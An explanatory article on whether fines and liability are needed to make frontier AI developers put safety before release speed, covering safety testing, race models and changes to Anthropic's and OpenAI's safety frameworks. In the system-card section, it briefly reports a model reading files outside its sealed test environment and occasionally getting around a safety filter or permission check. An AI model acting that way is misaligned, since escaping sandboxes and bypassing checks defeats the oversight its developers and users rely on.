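# Are financial sanctions necessary to make AI developers put safety ahead of release speed?

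## What does it mean to say that fines are necessary for AI safety?

Financial sanctions are payments the law imposes on companies for unsafe or unlawful conduct. Governments use them against polluters, banks and drug makers, and many lawyers, legislators and researchers want to use them against AI companies too. The dispute is mainly about frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a new model and when to release it. Supporters of sanctions expect developers to cut testing short unless they lose money by doing so. Opponents reply that customers, investors and reputation already give developers reason to be careful, or that governments can control releases directly.

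### Safety work before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a roughly 200-page report published on September 1, illustrates what the work involves. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's staff first tested for dangerous abilities. They concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. They also concluded, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Other tests covered hacking and how much the model could speed up AI research.

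Anthropic uses the results to build safeguards, mainly filters that block risky requests about biology or computer security. The public gets the version with all the safeguards, and only vetted users get the less restricted one. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked the findings on AI research. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found that the model had got around a safety filter or a permission check in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

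European rules set similar requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose models must submit a safety report before release, give safety work adequate resources and report serious incidents on tight deadlines.

All this takes engineers and chips that a developer could use for its next product. Engineers who write tests for weapons knowledge are not improving the model's coding, and the tests run on the same kind of scarce chips that train and serve models. Safeguards also make the product worse for some customers. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the previous version, that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The earlier release meant that the filters would sometimes catch harmless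 requests, though on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

Time is usually the scarcest resource. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that safety and revenue had until recently been "100% in alignment", because business customers dislike unpredictable models. Now, she said, "the tension is about time", because abilities grow faster than the company can work out the risks. A delay matters more when competitors are close. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against an agency that would approve AI the way drugs are approved, saying that the United States leads China by only six to nine months, so "every month counts". Commentators speak of an AI race when the gain from releasing first is so large that a developer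 can lose its lead by spending time on safety.

### Kinds of sanction

People often call any payment a "fine", but the kinds of payment work differently. A company pays a civil penalty to the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was harmed. For example, a statute might require developers to publish a safety framework, a document saying which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. A developer that didn't publish one would owe the penalty. "Fine" is the everyday word for such a payment, and the usual legal word in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators can fine a company that fails to label AI-generated content properly (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Criminal courts also impose fines.

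Damages go to the people who suffered the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue for the cost of the damage. If the managers had known about the hole and carried on anyway, a court might add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. A law can also make a company surrender its profits, such as everything it earned from a model while it was skipping required tests. For example, according to the Digital Citizens Alliance, an American internet-safety group, Google forfeited $500 million to settle federal charges that it knowingly took advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that sold drugs illegally to Americans.

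What triggers a payment affects what a company focuses on. LawAI, a legal research institute, made this point about a Californian proposal that would have penalised developers for inadequate safety plans. LawAI wanted developers to pay for the harm itself, so that they would ask what makes a system safe and not merely "what boxes they have to check". The two main rules for such damages are negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the standard example of strict liability, in which someone who keeps a tiger is liable to anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

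Other measures involve no payment. A court can order a company not to release a model, and a government can make it withdraw one. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of what it called the administration's "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Three weeks without a flagship product may well cost more in lost sales than a fine would, but the withdrawal wasn't a financial sanction because it required no payment. The distinction is less clear for court orders, because courts commonly enforce them by fining those who disobey.

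An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The worm's damage is an externality as long as strangers pay for the repairs. If the developer has to pay them damages, the cost shifts back to the developer. A reputational penalty is the loss of sales, staff, investment or share value that follows bad news about a company, apart from any legal payment. A bank imposes one if it cancels its contract with the developer after hearing about the worm.

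### Necessary, sufficient or useful

A measure is necessary for a result if the result will not happen without it. It is sufficient if it produces the result on its own, and useful if it makes the result more likely. Seat belts are useful for surviving a crash, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient, because some people survive without one and others die wearing one.

Arguments about AI companies often shift between claims of necessity and claims of sufficiency. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether letting people sue might be enough, which is a question about sufficiency. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said it was not, because litigation "can take a decade or more" and existing law had gaps. Marcus (2026) returned to the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, citing aviation, which has both regulation and liability and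 in his view needs both. His example counters the claim that lawsuits make rules unnecessary, but it doesn't establish whether rules alone would have made aviation safe.

Critics of big technology companies often cite the $5 billion fine that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on 87 million people. Facebook's market value then rose by $10 billion, probably because investors had feared something worse. The Digital Citizens Alliance concludes that fines of this size do not deter such companies. At most, the episode is evidence that a single fine of that size is not enough. It does not show how Facebook would have treated its users' data with no prospect of a fine, so it does not show whether fines are necessary.

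### Three claims under one slogan

"Developers will not put safety first unless it costs them not to" can mean at least three things. To compare them, we can say that a developer puts safety first if it delays or restricts a release when its tests show a serious unsolved risk, even though waiting will lose it sales or its lead.

The boldest version of the claim is that *no developer would put safety ahead of release speed without penalties*. It is also the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough. The best evidence against it would be a developer that gave up a valuable release when it had nothing to fear from regulators or courts. Evidence for it would be a run of cases in which every developer, including those that talk most about safety, released on schedule despite known dangers. Anthropic may be a counterexample. Earlier in 2026 it held back its first Mythos-class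 model from general customers, although, as Amodei said in the interview that McDowell published, "they all would love to use it". But she is describing her own company's motives, and a firm that markets itself on safety may gain customers by such restraint, so the case is evidence against the claim but doesn't quite refute it.

*Without fines, some developers would put safety ahead of release speed, but too few of them or too little.* Most serious advocates of penalties hold this view. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that frontier companies "continue to underinvest in safety" and gives three reasons: a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability does not deter it from risking the largest disasters; competitors push each other to hurry; and regulation lags behind the technology. One careful developer would not refute this claim, because a single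 careless one could cause the disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that one company's carelessness can weaken the others' reasons to be careful. Evidence for the claim would include shrinking test periods, broken promises, or known faults left in released models. Evidence against it would include a record of all the leading developers, newcomers included, meeting a demanding outside standard while facing little legal risk. The claim is difficult to assess because "too few" and "too little" presuppose a standard for how much safety work is enough. Economists try to supply one by asking what a developer would spend if it bore all the harm itself.

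The claim can mean that no other measure could replace financial penalties. Testing it requires comparing policies, so the conduct of unregulated companies tells us little. It would be evidence against the claim if an industry became safe through licensing, insurance or customer pressure, with fines and damages playing no real part, and evidence for it if such measures repeatedly failed until financial penalties were added.

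Someone can accept one of these three claims and reject another. For example, they can believe that every developer would rush if left alone and still reject penalties, because they think an agency should approve each model before release. The claim that no developer would behave well gets the most attention, but finding one that did would barely weaken the case for penalties. Strictly speaking, penalties are necessary only if developers otherwise do too little and no other measure would make up the difference.

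### The missing baseline

A clean test of these claims would compare developers who might have to pay for unsafe conduct with developers who could not, but the second group has never existed. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, American injury law requires everyone, by default, to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. This duty does not depend on an AI statute or a contract with the victim, so it has applied to AI companies since they opened. Lawyers in Britain and Canada work with similar principles.

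Developers have always faced some threat of financial penalties, but how large a threat is uncertain. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. A one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $1 billion, for example, is an expected penalty of $10 million. For AI, both the size and the chance are guesses. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models, and they could not say when courts would treat a misuse of a model as foreseeable. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to harm.

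As a result, both sides can explain almost any event. When a company delays a model, believers in sanctions can credit the fear of lawsuits, and sceptics can credit conscience or customers. When a company rushes, believers can say it had too little to fear, and sceptics can say penalties do not work.

Developers come closest to facing no financial penalty for harms that courts are poorly equipped to handle under injury law. van der Merwe and colleagues give election interference as an example, since it rarely causes a definite injury to a specific person. Yet Anthropic tested its September model on election integrity and on its ability to run covert influence campaigns, so at least one developer does some safety work where damages are unlikely. This is weak evidence of what developers would do without penalties, because Anthropic must also satisfy Californian and European safety rules, and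 an election scandal would hurt its reputation. Without a penalty-free case to study, researchers have to rely on indirect comparisons, such as conduct before and after a penalty rose, or the experience of other industries.

### The main camps

Advocates of fines want them to be large enough to hurt companies financially. The Digital Citizens Alliance proposes fining a percentage of global revenue that rises with each violation, and making companies surrender any profits made while they knowingly broke the rules. Advocates of liability would rather have developers pay for actual harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill imposing strict liability for catastrophes. Advocates of pre-release regulation want the state to set safety standards and check that models meet them before release. Van der Merwe and colleagues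 would like to have both this and lawsuits, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Those who rely on markets and reputation expect safety to attract customers, as it did for the carmaker Volvo, which AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* uses as a model in arguing for rewarding safe companies.

Few people belong wholly to one camp. In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down without asking for an approval regime in return, because product liability and market pressure already disciplined them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks opposes regulation, but product liability disciplines companies through the prospect of paying damages, which is a financial sanction.

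## Why might a developer spend too little on safety if nothing penalised it?

Economic theory offers two reasons. First, a company pays for all of its own testing but suffers only part of the harm if its model causes a disaster, so much of the benefit of being careful goes to other people. Second, a company with close rivals may hurry even when a disaster would ruin it too, because being careful can make it lose the race. Charging companies for the damage they cause corrects the first problem but may not be enough to correct the second.

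### One company and no rivals

Economists call harm to strangers an externality and have studied the problem since Arthur Pigou's work of 1920. To see how large its effect on safety spending can be, suppose a developer spends x million dollars on safety before releasing a model that might cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is p0 with no spending and p0·exp(−kx) with it, where k measures how effective the spending is. This form assumes diminishing returns, because engineers fix the easiest faults first. The disaster would do H million dollars of harm, and the developer would bear a share s of it through its own losses, such as customers, equipment and any damages it had to pay.

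A developer that cares only about money wants to make its expected cost as small as possible:

x + s·H·p0·exp(−kx)

Another million dollars of safety work is worthwhile as long as it lowers the second part by more than a million. The saving per extra million is k·p0·s·H·exp(−kx), which shrinks as spending grows, and the developer stops when it reaches 1. Solving for x gives

x = ln(k·p0·s·H)/k

or zero if that number is negative.

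The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose p0 is 2%, H is $100 billion, and k is 0.01, so each million dollars spent on safety removes about 1% of the remaining risk.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | about $300 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| A tenth | about $69 million | 1% | $1 billion |
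| A twentieth | nothing | 2% | $2 billion |

The company that bears a tenth of the harm saves about $230 million on safety and adds $900 million to the expected harm. This choice is rational for the company, because spending another $1 million on testing would cut the total expected harm by $10 million but the company's share of it by only $1 million, which is what the testing costs.

Delay widens the gap. Suppose each dollar of safety work also costs the company a dollar in revenue because the model reaches the market later. Safety then costs twice as much, and the formula becomes x = ln(k·p0·s·H/2)/k. The company that bears a tenth of the harm now spends nothing, and the company that bears all of it cuts its spending to about $230 million. That second cut is bad for society if customers buy a similar model from a competitor, because society then loses little from the delay and the right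 amount is still close to $300 million. If customers do without the model instead, the delay is a real loss to society too.

Damages raise the share s directly. A civil penalty for skipping tests instead makes low safety spending expensive even when no disaster follows. But s also rises if customers would leave after a disaster or managers would hate to cause one. The model therefore supports making the company feel more of the harm, while leaving open whether the law has to do it. The law's effect is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

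The formula also multiplies s by p0, so a company that underestimates the risk behaves like one that bears little of the harm. A developer that would bear the whole $100 billion but believes the starting risk is 0.2%, when it is 2%, spends the same $69 million as the one that bears a tenth of the harm. Some of the underspending that people blame on bad incentives may therefore come from optimism. A penalty can offset the effect of that optimism on spending without correcting the developer's estimate of the risk.

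### Teams racing for one prize

Companies with rivals can spend too little on safety even if a disaster would harm them as much as anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

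Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. The price is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the price balance when

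safety level = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. A large μ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners, so teams have less reason to cut them.

The formula also shows why disaster is more likely with more teams. A team with ten rivals rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness, but skimping on safety raises its chance of winning by as much as before. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is greatest (e = 1) and μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

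| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities can make development more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so a leader that is barely in front takes very little.

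Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is halved and μ is raised to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when both enmity and μ are low.

This model includes only the racing teams, and in a disaster every team loses everything it could have won. They still take the risk because losing the race also hurts them. However, the teams choose only once and cannot respond to one another, which matters a great deal.

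### Safe and unsafe play, round by round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. In each round, two teams choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development. A SAFE team pays a cost c and moves one step. An UNSAFE team pays nothing and moves v steps (v > 1). The teams divide the round's market income, b, in proportion to their speed. Others may find out that a team chose UNSAFE, in which case that team earns nothing that round and a SAFE rival takes all of b.

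The first team to complete W steps wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A team that skipped safety precautions may then lose everything in a disaster. The probability of a disaster rises with the proportion of rounds in which the team skipped them, up to a maximum of p if it always did.

In the main example, the cost is 1, the market income is 4, an UNSAFE team moves 1.5 steps a round, and the race takes 100 steps for a prize of 10,000. The prize is worth about 100 a round, so the market income hardly matters. With a disaster risk of 60%, a team earns roughly the following average amounts from the prize per round.

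| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team always SAFE | 50 | 0 |
| Team always UNSAFE | 60 | 30 |

Two SAFE teams split the prize and earn 50 each. An UNSAFE team finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it beats a SAFE team and would earn 150 a round, but it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, which reduces its average to 60. Each team therefore does better by being UNSAFE whatever the other does, and both end up averaging 30 instead of 50.

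To see which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulated a population of teams that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Two thresholds separate the outcomes:

- SAFE play is better for the teams as a group if p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% in the example.
- SAFE play spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78%.

The 3 comes from comparing the prizes each team wins against the two kinds of rival. An UNSAFE team wins a whole prize against a SAFE rival and half a prize against an UNSAFE one, for a total of one and a half. A SAFE team wins half a prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one, so the UNSAFE team's total is three times as large.

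If the risk is below 33%, skipping precautions is better for the group, and it is also what teams end up doing. Above 78%, teams end up taking precautions without any outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, the group would be better off if teams took precautions, but they tend to skip them, and Han and colleagues argue that only this middle range needs regulation. As the number of teams rises above two, the top of this range rises too, until no level of risk is enough to make teams take precautions without outside pressure, because a single team that skips them can take the prize.

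Being caught neglecting safety makes little difference in such a short race. A team that is caught loses its market income of 4, while the prize is worth 100 a round. The result is the same if the team loses its market income in every later round too. A penalty based on current sales could fail for the same reason if companies are competing for something much larger.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income decides the outcome. SAFE teams mostly prevail, and the chance of being found out is the main restraint on the others. In some cases, teams are more careful than is good for them.

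"Better for the group" here counts only the teams' earnings. Counting harm to the public as well would reduce the lower threshold, the risk above which safe play is the better choice. It would fall from 33% to about 17% if a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to the value of the prize, and to about 3% if that harm were nine times the prize. Teams that ignored the harm would behave as before, so the range of risks that needs regulation would be much wider than in the original model.

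### Sanctions, rewards and binding promises

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), gave SAFE teams ways to influence the others. A team could punish an UNSAFE rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. It could also reward a SAFE rival by speeding it up with knowledge or staff. Either action also slowed the team that took it. These punishments resemble fines only loosely, because they come from competitors and take away time rather than money.

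In the middle range of risk, punishment in most cases reduced unsafe play at least as well as rewards did. It helped even when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender. In the extreme case, where punishment stopped both teams, nobody won the prize by playing unsafely, and safe play prevailed throughout the middle range.

Rewards helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. For example, if a reward slowed the giver by 1.5 steps and sped up the recipient by 3, rewarding teams could outcompete UNSAFE ones once the risk was above 44%, compared with 78% for SAFE teams that gave no rewards. Rewards worked better than punishment when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more. However, SAFE teams that accepted rewards without giving any always did better than the givers.

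The ranking changes when the risk is low. Skipping precautions is then better for the group, but punishment that harmed its target a lot and the punisher little still suppressed it. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that strong sanctions suit technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft and medical products. This advice depends on leaving out harm to outsiders. If the public would bear most of the harm, fewer of the suppressed projects would have been worthwhile.

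In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to punish carelessness without knowing the risk beforehand. Before each race, two teams can agree to play SAFE, and the agreement binds them only if both accept. A team that refuses may take risks freely, but if a team accepts and then plays UNSAFE, its partner or an outside institution slows it down.

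When the risk was low, teams that openly refused to commit took over, so useful risk-taking survived. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams made agreements, kept them and punished partners that didn't. Refusing to commit brought no advantage there because committed teams played UNSAFE against refusers, who then had no careful opponent to overtake. At a risk of 60%, teams played UNSAFE less often than with punishment alone, for most combinations of how much punishment harmed the punished team and how much it harmed the punisher.

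The commitments are voluntary only at the start, because teams that break them face sanctions, though this result sometimes appeals to people who dislike regulation. When punishment was inefficient, some teams made promises and broke them. Han (2022) compared three policies in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. With no sanctions, there was too much unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk. With sanctions for everyone, there was too little unsafe behaviour at low risk. Sanctioning only broken commitments avoided most of both problems.

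All these results assume that any team can interact with any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the teams in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Teams chose unsafe development less often at almost every level of risk, whereas a grid where every team has the same number of neighbours made very little difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential companies.

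### Newer models

A more recent model, in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), includes financial penalties for companies. Two companies could each release a transformative AI worth V, and the first to do so gets all of V. Releasing it costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each company loses D, no matter which of them released it.

Each company compares releasing with letting its rival release. It expects to lose (1 − π)·D from a disaster either way, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. It releases once the prize, V, exceeds I/π, the cost of releasing divided by the chance that the AI is safe. Suppose releasing costs $10 billion, the AI is 90% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each company $100 billion. The companies will release once the prize is worth about $11 billion. Between $11 billion and $22 billion,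 they release even though they expect to lose money overall, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". Someone who counted both companies' losses would wait until the prize was worth about $33 billion.

A penalty that only the releasing company owes does affect its decision about when to release. In the example, a $50 billion liability for an unsafe release would raise the point of release to about $17 billion, and one of $200 billion, twice what each company would lose in the disaster, would raise it to the ideal $33 billion. Guaranteeing the slower company a third of the prize would have the same effect as the larger liability.

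Tan accepts that no company could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, and expects liability to work best for disasters that society survives. A company might also decide that total dominance is worth the penalty, which is why the paper combines liability with sharing the prize.

Tan proposes that companies deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they release an AI without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. But in the equations, the company pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, so the rule of twice the damage does not directly apply to the proposed scheme.

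The model also implies that believing it is safer than its rival can lead a company to release its AI. With the same figures, a developer that thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80% will release at any value of V, because letting the rival go first seems so dangerous.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rival will release if the company waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, with no government or penalties. Safety research advances at its own fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

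Whether the firms race depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from moving ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the risk, measured as a rate over time, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety research. Between those values, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer the slower one, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

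Self-interest can therefore restrain a race, contrary to what Tan's model implies, but only when the danger to the firms' own profits is large. A risk that doesn't slow the firms could still be far too large for the public, and penalties would be most useful in such cases. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain a slowdown more easily if they took any losses to society into account, and a financial sanction is one way to make them do so.

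Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can cheat and build up a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams that choose only once have a reason to gamble when they know a rival is close, whereas teams in a continuing race can use that knowledge to respond when a rival speeds up. The continuing race is closer to how AI companies operate.

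Two other recent models look at developers' relations with users instead of the race between developers. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), an institution punishes developers that release unsafe systems. Strong punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, but weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even take over. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) replaces the institution with press coverage that damages a developer's reputation. Such coverage can also produce safe behaviour, but it fails if it is unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

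### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

The argument that developers underspend on safety because the harm falls on strangers doesn't require a race or a prize, but the argument from rivalry depends heavily on a large prize for the winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that don't mind losing choose complete safety. In Tan's model, splitting the prize equally removes any reason to release early. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as variable and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

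Several frontier developers now sell competing AI models and replace them within months, as Anthropic did between June and September 2026. That looks more like a series of small prizes than a single large one. A short race for one large prize is a better description if one company will eventually pull so far ahead that the others cannot catch up. That forecast about the technology is an assumption in the race models, not a finding.

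Rivalry also leads teams to skip safety only if safety takes time. In Han and colleagues' short race, SAFE and UNSAFE teams that moved at the same speed would tie, and nobody would gain by skipping precautions. But even a tiny speed advantage brings the problem back, because it wins the entire prize while adding almost nothing to what the group earns. As the UNSAFE team's relative speed, v, approaches 1, the range of disaster risk in which the group wants safety but the teams abandon it runs from about 0% to 67%, which is wider than at a speed of 1.5. In real markets, though, a company that releases a day late doesn't lose all its customers. If a short delay costs a company only slightly more than releasing on time, faster testing methods would achieve some of what people expect from penalties.

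The one-company model depends on the assumption that disasters mainly hurt outsiders. A developer that bore all the harm would spend the right amount on safety. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, which would make the company's share of the harm larger than critics suppose. In a race, though, even a large risk to the developer itself may not be enough to make it spend the right amount.

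*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to that worry. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online to play a race much like the one above. Each played a company competing with one other. Unsafe play moved a player 1.5 steps and paid more in every round, but it raised the chance that the player would lose everything after winning or tying. For a player who was always unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

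The planned comparison found no difference in unsafe play between the groups facing a 60% and a 90% risk, although in the theoretical analysis, starting safe and then copying the rival was the only equilibrium strategy at 90% but not at 60%. Players responded more to each other than to the size of the risk. When neither player was ahead, a player who had played safe in the previous round had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe play if the opponent had played unsafe in that round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

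Losing all one's winnings is much like a severe penalty, so the result suggests that higher penalties may change behaviour less than the formulas predict. This evidence is limited because the experiment included no actual penalties, the findings about rivals came from unplanned analyses, and a board with lawyers and months to decide may weigh a 90% risk more carefully than someone playing a short game online.

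Another objection is that safety work can pay for itself by making a product better. Daniela Amodei, for example, has remarked that business customers dislike unpredictable models. To include this in the one-company model, suppose each dollar of safety work brings in r dollars of extra sales, so that its net cost is 1 − r dollars. The company then spends x = ln(k·p0·s·H/(1 − r))/k. If r is 0.5, a company that bears a tenth of the harm spends about $139 million, twice as much as before, and one that bears a twentieth spends $69 million instead of nothing. If r is 1 or more, the company does safety work even if strangers bear all the harm, and stops only when further work no longer brings in enough sales to cover its cost.

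The value of r must differ greatly between kinds of safety work. Customers notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files, so fixing those faults increases sales. They gain little from tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and filters that block harmless requests along with dangerous ones can drive them away. A developer guided by its sales would therefore spend freely on reliability and much less on preventing disasters that would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

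## Have AI companies put release speed ahead of safety?

AI companies have sometimes hurried and sometimes held back. In 2026 alone, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI cancelled a new model shortly before its planned launch because it did badly in safety tests. The evidence for such events varies in quality. Companies' own publications document some of them, journalists have reported others based on accounts from insiders, most of them unnamed, and a few are allegations in undecided lawsuits.

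### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It ranked safeguards in "AI Safety Levels" and linked them to what a model could do. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this commitment as covering release as well as training.

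Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed this general promise when it took effect on February 24. This comparison relies on the new text, which also describes the old approach.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Anthropic pauses until they are | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations |
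| Rivals take fewer precautions | This makes no difference to Anthropic's duties | This can release Anthropic from the duty to delay |
| Strictest safeguards, for future models | Anthropic requires them of itself | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving AI systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a system. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system can make a convincing case that catastrophic risk is under control. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the race models predict that companies will skip precautions.

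Anthropic's explanation also resembles those models. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

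In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition for not keeping the promise. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those safeguards loosely, but thought this would defeat the promise's purpose.

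Anthropic also said in the announcement that the existing safeguards, which it had activated in May 2025, had come "at reasonable costs". The company therefore kept the promise while the costs were reasonable and withdrew it when it expected them to rise. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders consider this a broken commitment. Anthropic could answer that it had always called the policy a living document, and that the new version added duties, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and outside review in some cases.

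This is good evidence that rivalry weakens safety promises, because Anthropic documented both the change and its competitive motive. It is weaker evidence about safety itself, because a company can drop a promise to pause without ever reaching the point where it would have had to pause. The episode also shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary commitment. Anthropic needed only its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. The change log in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions in under five months.

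### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had allowed for the same problem ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

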